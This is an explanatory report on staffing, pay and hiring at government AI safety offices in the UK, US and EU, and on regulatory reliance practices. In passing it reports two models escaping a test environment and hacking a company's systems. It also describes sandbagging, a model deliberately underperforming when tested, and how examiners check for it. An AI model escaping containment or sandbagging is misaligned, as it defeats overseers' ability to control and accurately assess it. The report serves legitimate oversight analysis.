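# Scarce AI safety expertise in government and the use of international institutions to supplement it

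## What do governments need AI safety experts for, and how many do they have?

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices to study and test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. All three need AI safety expertise, meaning the technical skill to test such models for dangerous abilities and behaviour and to judge the safeguards around them. Few people have this expertise, and the companies that build the models also want to hire them.

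A government short of AI safety experts can try to recruit more, or it can use work done by others, such as another country's test results, reports from international expert panels, or a rulebook that several governments share. How much it can rely on others' work depends on what it needs experts to do and how many it already has.

### The work

Much of the work is evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. The AI Security Institute's listed research areas include whether models can help with cyber attacks, how strong the safeguards against misuse are, whether models behave as intended, whether people can keep control of a model that does not, and whether a model could copy itself or manipulate humans. These are separate specialities, so someone who can build a realistic computer network for a model to attack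 will usually not know which steps in growing a pathogen a beginner would fail at.

Offices also have to read the long safety reports, called system cards, that developers usually publish with major releases. An official who has never run an evaluation will struggle to see what such a report leaves out. Someone must also set thresholds and standards, deciding in advance how much help to a would-be attacker is too much, which test result indicates that a model can give that much help, and what a developer must do once a model reaches that threshold.

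Investigating incidents is the newest part of the job. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An office investigating such a case has to reconstruct from logs what the models did, find the safeguard that failed, and work out whether other developers' models would do the same.

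### One report, four judgements

Suppose a developer sends a government office a report on a new model. The developer has set its danger threshold for hacking at a 50% success rate on a set of hard attack tasks. The model succeeded on 10%, so the developer concludes that it needs no extra protection. Someone in the office has to decide whether to accept that conclusion.

The test may understate what the model can do, because scores depend on the instructions, the software tools, the computing power and the number of tries. If 10% is the chance of success on a single attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An attacker who can retry at will would then be using a model far above the threshold. Real attempts are not independent, since a model often fails a task repeatedly for the same reason, and a failed attack may alert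 the defender. The real chance of success over twenty attempts is therefore probably between 10% and 88%, and estimating it takes experience with such tests.

Safeguards also affect the score. Commercial models refuse many requests for help with hacking, and refusals count as failures. If the developer left the safeguards on during testing, the 10% understates how much the model could help a user who gets around them. An office therefore wants the model tested with safeguards off, and a serious attempt to break the safeguards when they are on.

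A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, in the worst case by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A summary score cannot reveal this, so an examiner checks for it by reading transcripts of the test, including the model's written reasoning, and comparing results on tasks that look more and less artificial.

The tasks used to test a model also have to match the threat. Solving hacking puzzles with known solutions is weak evidence that a model could break into a live network that people are defending. A virology quiz does not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work with the model's help.

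Weak elicitation, active safeguards and sandbagging all lower the measured score, while a poor match between task and threat can raise or lower it. A finding of "below the threshold" therefore needs far more checking than a finding of "above" it, and it is also the finding a developer would rather report. Checking one such finding for one risk might occupy a few specialists for a short while, but a frontier release raises several risks at once, and several developers release models every year.

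### Where the offices came from

The UK moved first, setting up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 that became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit that November. The US founded an institute the same month, with an initial budget of $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *EU AI Office*. Both later dropped "safety" from their names. The UK body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US one became CAISI a few months later. Japan and Canada opened smaller institutes in 2024, Canada's with C$50 million over five years. Several of these bodies now run joint tests through an international network.

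By contrast, the European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024 to carry out a law, and research is only part of its work.

### Counting the experts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest of these technical teams, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The institute put its whole workforce at about 200 in *Director AISI*, a June 2026 job advert. A figure of 250 also circulates, but the institute's own count is safer to use.

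CAISI is much smaller. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from mid-2026, put its funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress, the same sum the institute started with, and half of a two-year loan. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies fewer than about 70 people in the US office. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, the administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, and the wider request would pay for 34 new AI posts in the programme that includes CAISI. If all of those posts went to CAISI, its staff would grow by half or more.

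The EU AI Office's staff size is harder to determine because published totals range from 125 to 165. Most of the difference comes from confusing planned staff numbers with actual ones, and old headcounts with new ones.

*EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reported the Commission's May 2024 plan for the office to have more than 140 staff when it started work on 16 June. Only 60 of them already worked at the Commission, and the other 80 had yet to join, according to *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) counted about 85 staff that December, with only around 30 assigned to implementing the Act. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, was arguing for a bigger office and so had a reason to stress the shortfall, but the EU's own data portal also put the total below 140, at just over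 100 in mid-2025.

The European Commission's AI Office seems to have reached its planned size only in 2026. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a total of more than 140. By early August a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The New Indian Express still printed "around 125" in October. That matches the "more than 125" on the Commission's web page, which looks outdated.

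That leaves the figure of 165 to explain. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office. Adding 38 to 125 gives 163, so the higher total may have been calculated in a similar way. But 38 is also close to the size of the existing safety unit, so the article may be describing people who already worked there.

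The safety unit matters most here because it deals with the most capable models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the whole office's responsibilities at well over 100. Virkkunen said the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan reported 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, drawing on Politico, reported 37. Vacancies or departures could explain the small difference. The unit has to cover four kinds of risk that the Commission has singled out (chemical, biological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and mass manipulation). An even split would put about ten people on each, but the staff are probably not evenly split, given the skew towards cybersecurity.

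| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Yearly budget | Legal powers over developers | Date and source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 200 | Over 100 | £66m | None; developers give access by agreement | June 2026 for staff; AI Security Institute |
| US CAISI | Under about 70 (inferred) | – | About $15m; $27m requested for 2027 | None; voluntary agreements | Mid-2026; Transformer, House Science Committee |
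| EU AI Office | 140 to 145 | – | – | Can demand information and model access, run evaluations, fine developers, restrict models | Mid-2026; Pisonero Hernández, Dagens PS |
| Safety unit within the EU AI Office | 35 to just over 40 | More than half | – | Supervises the most capable models under the powers above | Mid-2026; Pisonero Hernández, Stan, Dagens PS |

Expertise in AI safety and authority over developers belong to different institutions. The UK's AISI has the experts but cannot order a developer to do anything. The EU can fine a developer or take its model off the market, but it has perhaps a third of AISI's technical strength to decide when it should. The US is home to most of the leading developers, yet its office, CAISI, is small, and Transformer found that no company or federal agency has a legal duty to listen to it. When the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's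 models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them days earlier, with little effect on the decision.

AISI has some influence despite its lack of authority. Transformer noted that the safety reports for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. But AISI depends on developers choosing to show it their models.

Nobody has a settled method for estimating how many experts would be enough. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet, cited in Dagens PS, estimated that supervising the most capable models in the EU would probably take more than 150 people, about four times as many as the present unit has. The number needed depends heavily on how much checking the office does itself.

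### What the EU can now demand

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The law-firm briefing on Mondaq describes how the AI Office can escalate its use of them. The office can begin with a formal request for information, which must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A provider that ignores a request, answers misleadingly or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

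Regulators need more expertise to use stronger powers. A lawyer can draft an information request and notice that an answer is missing. Judging the quality of a technical answer takes someone who could have written it, and regulators who order a company to withdraw a model must be able to answer objections from the engineers who built it.

The office used its mildest enforcement power, requesting information, within about a month. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September; one may be the date they were sent and the other the date they were reported. The office asked developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission has not named, about safety, security, independent external evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In a separate set of requests, it asked more than 30 companies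 that had not published summaries of their training data how they comply with EU copyright rules.

Most of the requests concern copyright and need little AI safety expertise. The shortage of experts matters for the safety requests. If a developer replies that an outside evaluator found its model below a danger threshold, someone in a unit of about 40 people has to make the four judgements above.

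### The missing national authorities

The AI Office enforces only part of the Act. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including many that companies build on someone else's general-purpose model, and the Act requires these authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states by March 2026.

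In November 2026, 16 member states had not met the deadline. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists six that had chosen no authority at all: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia. Ten more had made a provisional decision that still needed formal approval. A late designation does not prove a lack of experts, since legislatures are slow and the EU amended the Act in the meantime. But each of these countries must also staff its authority, which is harder than naming one.

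At least one government, Estonia's, would rather not oversee AI alone. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that when the Commission pressed Estonia over its delay in setting up an AI supervision framework, Liisa Pakosta, the justice and digital affairs minister, said the necessary changes were under way but the best solution would be central oversight at EU level. She added that Estonia was looking for ways to share oversight with other member states.

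## Why do government AI offices struggle to recruit and keep AI safety researchers?

AI developers pay far more than governments, which is the usual explanation for the shortage. Government offices also lose candidates to slow procedures, nationality rules and short contracts, and some cannot promise that anyone will act on a researcher's findings. All of these offices recruit from a small field.

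### A small field

Even an office with money and open posts has few people to choose from. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer in 2025 that the AI Office needed people with a very niche profile, who are hard to find even without the requirement to move to Brussels. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, doubted that extra hiring capacity would solve the problem, because so few AI specialists hold European nationality.

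The field is also divided into specialities, so each search draws on only part of it. In July 2026 the European Commission began looking for about 40 contract staff to help enforce the AI Act during 2027. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of expert under "technology specialist" alone, including people who attack models to find weaknesses, people who protect a trained model's files from theft, and people who know about a particular danger such as biological weapons.

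Many AI safety researchers work for developers. LawAI, a legal research institute, interviewed practitioners in government, industry, universities and non-profits for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*. The report found that companies like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, while the US government's teams are small and overstretched.

LawAI also pointed out that because AI changes so quickly, the people working on the newest systems usually have the most current expertise. A researcher who leaves a developer for a government office will start to fall behind unless the office gets early access to new models. AISI advertises access to several frontier models before their release, which should help.

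Offices also recruit from one another. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the EU's safety unit, and Transformer found at least two people who had moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. These moves don't change the total number of experts in government.

### What the jobs pay

The Commission's July call places technology specialists in function group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract staff, and paralegals in group III, but gives no salaries. Transformer found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the AI Office's job adverts in 2025, and noted that EU staff pay very little tax.

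The EU's grading rules leave little room to offer experienced outsiders a higher starting grade. The European Commission (2025) advertised for a team leader in the AI Office with at least five years' legal experience. Unless a recruitment competition in the same field set a different grade, an outsider would start at AD5, the entry grade for administrators. The Commission could raise that to AD6 or AD7 if job market conditions required it, and to AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". This was a legal post, but the notice cites general rules for temporary staff, so a technical expert on the same kind of contract would probably face the same limits.

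The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays more than the civil service pay scale allows by adding a supplement. *Misuse Red Team*, its 2026 advert for researchers who attack the safeguards on frontier models, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a "technical allowance" adds £70,395, nearly half the total. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, which is about £21,600 a year at the top level. The contribution would be about £42,000 if it covered the allowance too.

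The think tank IFP assumed a typical technical salary of $195,200 at CAISI. That is the 2025 Washington rate for the top step of GS-15, the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale. IFP thought CAISI would need to pay senior researchers more, which it can do under special rules for scientific posts.

| Employer | Yearly pay | In US dollars | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | – | $55,000–120,000 | Job adverts in 2025; Transformer |
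| UK AISI | £65,000–145,000 | About $88,000–196,000 | Research posts in 2026, including the allowance; AI Security Institute |
| US CAISI | $195,200 | $195,200 | Top of the ordinary federal scale in 2025; IFP |
| Leading developers | – | $1 million or more | Packages that technical staff "can easily earn"; Transformer, 2025 |

The table converts pounds to dollars at $1.35, the rate in Transformer's article. At that rate, AISI's highest salary is within $1,000 of the top of the ordinary federal scale. CAISI's difficulties therefore probably don't come from a lower pay ceiling than AISI's, although a salary in Washington has to compete with what American developers pay and cover American living costs.

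Pre-tax salaries also exaggerate the pay gap between London and Brussels. UK income tax and national insurance would take about £56,000 of a £145,000 salary, leaving about £89,000 ($120,000) before the employee's pension contributions. The highest advertised EU salary is also $120,000, but EU staff pay a light EU tax instead of national income tax. The best-paid staff at the AI Office may therefore take home only somewhat less than the best-paid at AISI.

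AISI and the federal government both pay far less than AI developers. A $1 million package at a developer is about five times the top rate at AISI or the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, and Transformer reported that some packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much does pay explain?

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but cannot compete with what AI experts earn. This pay gap would explain why employees of AI developers turn the job down, but it explains less about researchers elsewhere. Transformer described the salaries as decent by academic standards, and the safety unit's first member of staff, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND.

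Some people close to US government hiring think pay is a secondary problem. Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski (2025), in *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series*, summarised a private discussion held in August 2024. One participant argued that government had no trouble attracting AI talent but that many candidates dropped out while waiting to be hired, and many others in the room agreed. However, they were discussing all kinds of AI jobs in government, including programme managers and policy analysts, few of whom would have million-dollar offers elsewhere.

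Pay does not decide every researcher's choice, and government offices hire some people from the best-paying companies. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Given AISI's pay ceiling, people like them very probably took large pay cuts. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led model alignment work at OpenAI. These cases show that some leading researchers will work for much less, but not how many refused.

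METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, could provide a better test of whether higher pay would solve the shortage, because it can pay more than a government and has no civil service rules to follow. Its salaries reportedly reach $503,000, though that figure is unconfirmed. If METR still struggles to fill its posts, governments could match its pay and remain short of researchers.

The Commission's search for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office also suggests that pay is not the whole explanation. According to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, the office had received dozens of applications by May 2025 but still had not filled the post. Pay could still have affected the quality of the applicants, since some may have been unsuitable and better-paid researchers may never have considered applying.

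Pay probably matters most for people at a leading developer, where the gap with government pay can be $800,000 a year or more. It matters less for university researchers, and it doesn't explain why offices lose people who have already decided to apply.

### Slow hiring

Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that potential recruits to the AI Office had taken other jobs while waiting on an application process that took several months.

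Some of the delay comes from the steps set out in the July 2026 call. Applicants had until 8 September to fill in a form and had to register in a separate database run by the EU's central recruitment office. Whenever a post becomes vacant, the Commission will search the forms for the best matches. It may then invite those people to sit a multiple-choice test, attend an interview, or both. Candidates must pass the test before the Commission can hire them, but passing does not guarantee a job. Since the 40 posts will open during 2027, someone who applied in August 2026 could wait well over a year for an offer. The Commission may also cancel or postpone the recruitment once it knows its budget.

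Outsiders applying for temporary posts face another delay. For the team leader job, the Commission gave priority to its own officials, officials of other EU institutions and people who had already passed an EU recruitment competition. It could recruit anyone else only if none of them was the best fit.

In the US, LawAI found that hiring routinely takes three to six months, even under special procedures meant to speed it up. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to judge specialists, which slows hiring and makes mistakes more likely. Participants in a discussion summarised by Hague and colleagues said that agencies sometimes recruit people to "do AI" without giving them a defined project, and the new staff drift into general IT work. An AI safety researcher in that position has good reason to leave.

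AISI's hiring process can also be long, with up to six stages for the red-team job, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. But these stages test whether candidates can do the research, and candidates don't have to pass a general civil service exam first.

### Who is allowed to apply

Candidates for the AI Office's contract posts must be citizens of an EU member state, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of another. The citizenship rule excludes Americans, Canadians and, since Brexit, Britons, even though London and Cambridge are two of the European AI hubs that Pal named. She said that in-demand European specialists often move to the United States for higher pay. They remain eligible, but the Commission has to persuade them to come back.

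EU institutions can employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, a post that would have given her a say in sanctions on large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron. Kroet reported that the Commission wanted a European for the scientific adviser post.

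Pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities may further narrow the choice of candidates. Transformer reported that this pressure had slowed hiring, although Baneth thought it was an unwritten political preference rather than a rule. The team leader advert partly supports his view. It strongly encouraged applications from 15 countries with too few staff in the Commission, but said that no job was reserved for any nationality and that selection would be based on merit.

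According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules. Security vetting still limits what a foreign recruit can do, because a counter-terrorism check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level of clearance usually requires ten. In its red-team job advert, AISI gives a "strong preference" to people eligible for the counter-terrorism check. A researcher who has just moved from California may therefore qualify for the job but be at a disadvantage.

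In the US, much of the work in a national security crisis would require clearances open only to citizens. LawAI notes that this excludes a significant portion of the AI experts living in the country. Even for citizens, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. LawAI adds that rules on past drug use may disqualify or deter some candidates, especially from Silicon Valley.

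### Company shares and short contracts

Developers often pay staff partly in shares or options, which creates a conflict of interest when one of them joins the government. An official who owns shares in a company gains from a favourable report on its models. Rules against such conflicts protect the public but can be expensive for the recruit.

Suppose a researcher with $2 million of shares in a developer is considering a two-year government job at $195,200 a year. The rules require her to sell the shares. If they then double in value, she will have missed a gain of $2 million, about five times her total government salary. Selling will have saved her $1 million if they halve instead, but most people who believe in their company's prospects will expect the shares to rise. LawAI found that short appointments make selling especially unattractive. Even a few months in government might also restrict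 what work someone can do long afterwards.

Short contracts make the sacrifice harder to justify. New contract staff at the AI Office get a one-year contract, which can be extended to a total of six years. Temporary staff hired on the terms in the team leader advert get one to three years, which can be extended once by up to two, for a maximum of five. Someone who leaves a permanent job and moves to Brussels may have to look for work again within a year. The office will also lose people just as they have become experienced. A temporary employee who joined when it opened in 2024 would reach the five-year limit in 2029.

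Some researchers would like a short stay in government, though. Participants in the US discussion wanted technical staff to move between companies and government to keep their skills current. They also wanted staff who left temporarily to keep their government employment and security clearance. A one-year contract that guarantees neither is much less attractive.

Even permanent US staff can run out of opportunities for promotion. Agencies sometimes hire technical recruits at GS-13, GS-14 or GS-15, at or near the top of the ordinary scale, to offer them better pay. Hague and colleagues report that these recruits may then stall early in their government careers. A 30-year-old hired at GS-15 could only be promoted to a position outside the ordinary scale.

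### Whether anyone will use the work

Government can offer work that matters, one of its main advantages over companies that pay more. AISI's advert promises direct influence on how governments and developers handle frontier models, freedom from product deadlines, and opportunities to publish. One participant in the US discussion thought government could offer more fulfilling work than other employers, but another said that it wears ideas down and that successes are rare.

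CAISI has found it hard to make that promise. Nobody has to follow its advice, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Morris noted in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* that the White House had set up a clearinghouse to find cybersecurity vulnerabilities and manage access to some advanced models, and that CAISI was not on the list of participating agencies. A researcher choosing between CAISI and a developer could reasonably conclude that the developer's safety team has more influence over what happens to a model.

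ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that people have left CAISI but doesn't explain why. Plausible reasons include frustration at having little influence and better offers elsewhere.

The EU's position is different because the AI Office has had real powers over developers since August 2026. If influence attracts researchers, the office should now find hiring easier. The 40 posts due in 2027 will be an early test, but the result will be hard to interpret if the Commission also changes the pay or the hiring procedure.

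### Why has AISI hired faster than the AI Office?

AISI pays more before tax than the AI Office, accepts almost any nationality for technical posts and has avoided much of the usual bureaucracy. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had designed it to act like a start-up. Any of these differences could explain why AISI has more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit.

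The two offices also differ in other ways. AISI started about a year earlier with more than twice the money. London has a larger concentration of AI researchers than Brussels, and Pal said European specialists tend to settle in hubs like London or Paris. AISI's staff mainly do research, while the AI Office's staff must enforce a law. Uuk noted this last difference but still found it hard to understand why the AI Office was so much less ambitious.

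Nearly all of these seven differences between the two offices favour AISI, so staff numbers cannot show which one mattered most. Finding out would require another office with some of AISI's advantages but not others. CAISI comes close, because its ordinary pay scale reaches the same level as AISI's but it has far fewer staff. However, Congress gives CAISI too little money to employ many more people, so its size is little evidence of how many would accept a job there.

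Records from the hiring process would be more useful. If most of the candidates the AI Office lost withdrew before receiving an offer, slow hiring would be the likely problem. If most refused offers, pay, contract length or the Brussels location would be more likely. The records would not show the effect of nationality rules, because the people those rules exclude never apply.

### Turnover at the top

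CAISI has lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. The people who know frontier models best have often worked for a developer, so some of the strongest candidates will hesitate to apply if having worked for a company the administration dislikes can end an appointment.

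Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. The Commerce Department gave no public reason. An official said the department had always understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The department promised a permanent director within weeks.

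CAISI still had no permanent leader on 8 November, with Raman filling in, ABC News reported. By then the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes an October plan to transfer three of the center's senior officials to report to two White House officials. A White House official said this would bring the center's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The change might give researchers more influence or expose their findings to political pressure, which would matter to anyone considering a job there.

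The EU has had trouble filling senior posts. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the post had been filled. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, had been covering the job. Delescluse is a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, as tportal noted, no direct experience in AI safety. An experienced official may be good at guiding a new unit through the Commission's procedures, but the unit then depends on its other staff for technical judgement.

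The Commission took even longer to find its lead scientific adviser, who oversees the science behind testing general-purpose models. MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an internal candidate with the right credentials would be hard to find, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified leader.

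External applications for the post of Lead Scientific Advisor at the AI Office closed in December 2024, and a year later the post was still empty. The Commission eventually chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Choosing an outside academic answers the objection to an internal appointment, but for more than a year, while the office was preparing to supervise frontier models, it had no senior scientist whose reputation could help it recruit others.

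AISI has lost senior people too. In November 2026 its careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, without giving dates or reasons. Jade Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and adviser to the prime minister at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) cites personal circumstances. She is now AISI's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI had an interim director from September 2025 and was advertising for a director in June 2026.

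Losing three people from senior technical roles is a setback for any institute, but the departures don't show that AISI has a general retention problem. Only Leung's reason is public, and it had nothing to do with the institute. How long ordinary researchers stay would be better evidence.

### What governments can do at home

Pay supplements have the clearest effect. AISI's allowance almost doubles the salary of its best-paid researchers without changing the pay scale for the rest of the civil service. It has probably helped AISI build its technical team, though nobody can separate its effect from those of open nationality rules and early access to models. Even with the allowance, AISI pays far less than developers do. If other governments copied it, they would compete with AISI for some of the same people.

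Secondments let a government borrow an expert whose employer keeps the job open. In the US, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows agencies to share the cost with a university or a non-profit, but it excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier developers. LawAI suggested that Congress could extend it to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. These would be essential, because a seconded employee might otherwise help assess their own company's model or see confidential information about a rival's. Developers may also refuse to lend staff in a crisis, when they need those people themselves. IFP regards such secondments as a stopgap that could not adequately staff even a small version of CAISI.

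LawAI found limits to two other ways US agencies can bring in outsiders quickly. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, allows a wider range of work but provides no way to share the cost with an outside employer.

Fellowship programmes bring in technical staff in groups for a fixed period. Participants in the US discussion said that nearly everyone in some of these programmes extended their stay, and credited this partly to the other fellows, who could share advice and complain together about the bureaucracy. The evidence is anecdotal, and the programmes covered general technology work. A fellowship for frontier model testers might lose more people to developers, particularly after giving them experience that developers want.

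For emergencies, LawAI proposed a national reserve of AI experts whom the government would vet in advance. Members would keep their normal jobs, train together and join the government for short periods when a crisis began. They would receive pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Clearing members beforehand would remove the longest delay in bringing them in. LawAI thought the reserve was the only one of its six proposals that might meet most of the government's emergency need for experts by itself.

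The reserve is still a proposal, and it wouldn't remove every obstacle. Non-citizens still couldn't do work that required clearance, and members with company shares would still have conflicts of interest. The reserve also wouldn't help much with daily work. A government needs people to read safety reports and test new models throughout the year, but an emergency team would arrive only after something had gone wrong. LawAI treats emergency capacity as an addition to permanent staff. It also recommended paying contractors to stay available for a crisis, which avoids some hiring rules but requires the government to sign the contracts well in advance.

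Agencies could also make better use of people they already employ. One participant in the US discussion guessed that government fails to identify 20% of its own AI talent, and few of those people are likely to specialize in frontier models. But an inventory of existing skills, which LawAI recommended, would cost little and could begin without new hiring powers.

A larger budget would help CAISI more than it would help an office with unfilled posts. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it were spent on nothing else, and the administration's $27 million request would pay for about 77. IFP thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million, including computing power and outside contractors, to do everything the government has asked of it.

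Congress has considered smaller increases. A bill in mid-2026 would have established CAISI in law and raised its funding to $20 million, Transformer reported. Congressional budget rules prevented its supporters from asking for more. Legal status could help recruitment even if funding stayed modest, because applicants would have less reason to fear that a new administration would close the office. Another bill would set up a charitable foundation for NIST that IFP says could pay for large fellowship programmes.

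The AI Office's expansion also depends on money that the EU has not yet approved. Even if the 2027 budget covers all 40 posts, the Commission will divide them among technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, so only some of the recruits will be able to test a model.

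## How can a regulator use another body's assessment and still make its own decision?

Hiring and training more specialists will take years, so a short-staffed AI office will often have to use tests that somebody else ran. Medicines regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. A small country's authority may have too few chemists and statisticians to examine a drug that a larger authority abroad has already examined. Repeating the work is slow, but if the authority copies the foreign decision, it gives up control over which drugs are sold.

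Many regulators now choose something in between, which they call reliance. The World Health Organization's guidance on good reliance practices (WHO, 2021) sets out the principles and cites a survey which found that reliance was widespread, especially among well-resourced authorities. Medical device regulators have similar reasons for using it. Their international forum, IMDRF (2026), notes that resources are becoming more constrained as health technologies grow more complex.

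### Who does the analysis and who answers for the decision

WHO defines reliance as giving significant weight to another body's assessment when making one's own decision. The relying regulator remains responsible for that decision even if it did little of the analysis. Recognition means accepting the other body's decision without further assessment, and it usually requires a binding legal provision.

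Two or more authorities can also split up a task, such as inspecting factories or writing technical guidelines, which is called work-sharing. A joint assessment is work-sharing on a single application. The company applies to several authorities at once, and they review the application in parallel or take different parts of it. They can pool their questions to the company, but each makes its own decision.

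| Arrangement | Who does the analysis | Who answers for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Mostly the source assessor; the relying authority checks that the work applies | The relying authority |
| Recognition | The source assessor | The source assessor decides, and the other authority adopts the decision under a rule or agreement |
| Work-sharing | Several authorities, each doing part of a task | Each authority, for its own decision |
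| Joint assessment | Several authorities, working on the same application | Each authority, for its own decision |

Suppose a foreign institute reports that a new AI model falls below the danger threshold for hacking. A regulator that recognised the institute's decisions would treat the model as cleared, while one practising reliance would read the report and check whether the institute's threshold matched the regulator's own law. The relying regulator could still restrict the model, and it would remain responsible for its decision if the model later helped someone attack a hospital. Reliance could suit the EU AI Office, whose technical staff is small relative to its legal powers.

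Mutual recognition takes a long time to arrange because each side usually has to show first that its system is equivalent to the other's. Reliance needs no treaty, and one country can rely on another without offering anything in return. WHO thinks an authority can generally use reliance under existing law unless that law forbids it.

### How WHO lends its assessments

WHO's prequalification programme assesses medicines and vaccines so that UN agencies know which ones they can buy. A prequalified medicine still needs approval, called registration, in each country where it is sold. In 2012, WHO began piloting a procedure that lets national authorities use its prequalification reports when they decide on registration. WHO (2016) sets out the procedure's terms.

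The manufacturer starts the process by sending the national authority the same technical file that WHO examined, asking for the accelerated procedure, and giving WHO written consent to share its reports with that country. The authority can accept or decline the request for each product. Within 30 days of receiving the manufacturer's consent, WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports and any laboratory results. The authority can then ask WHO to explain them.

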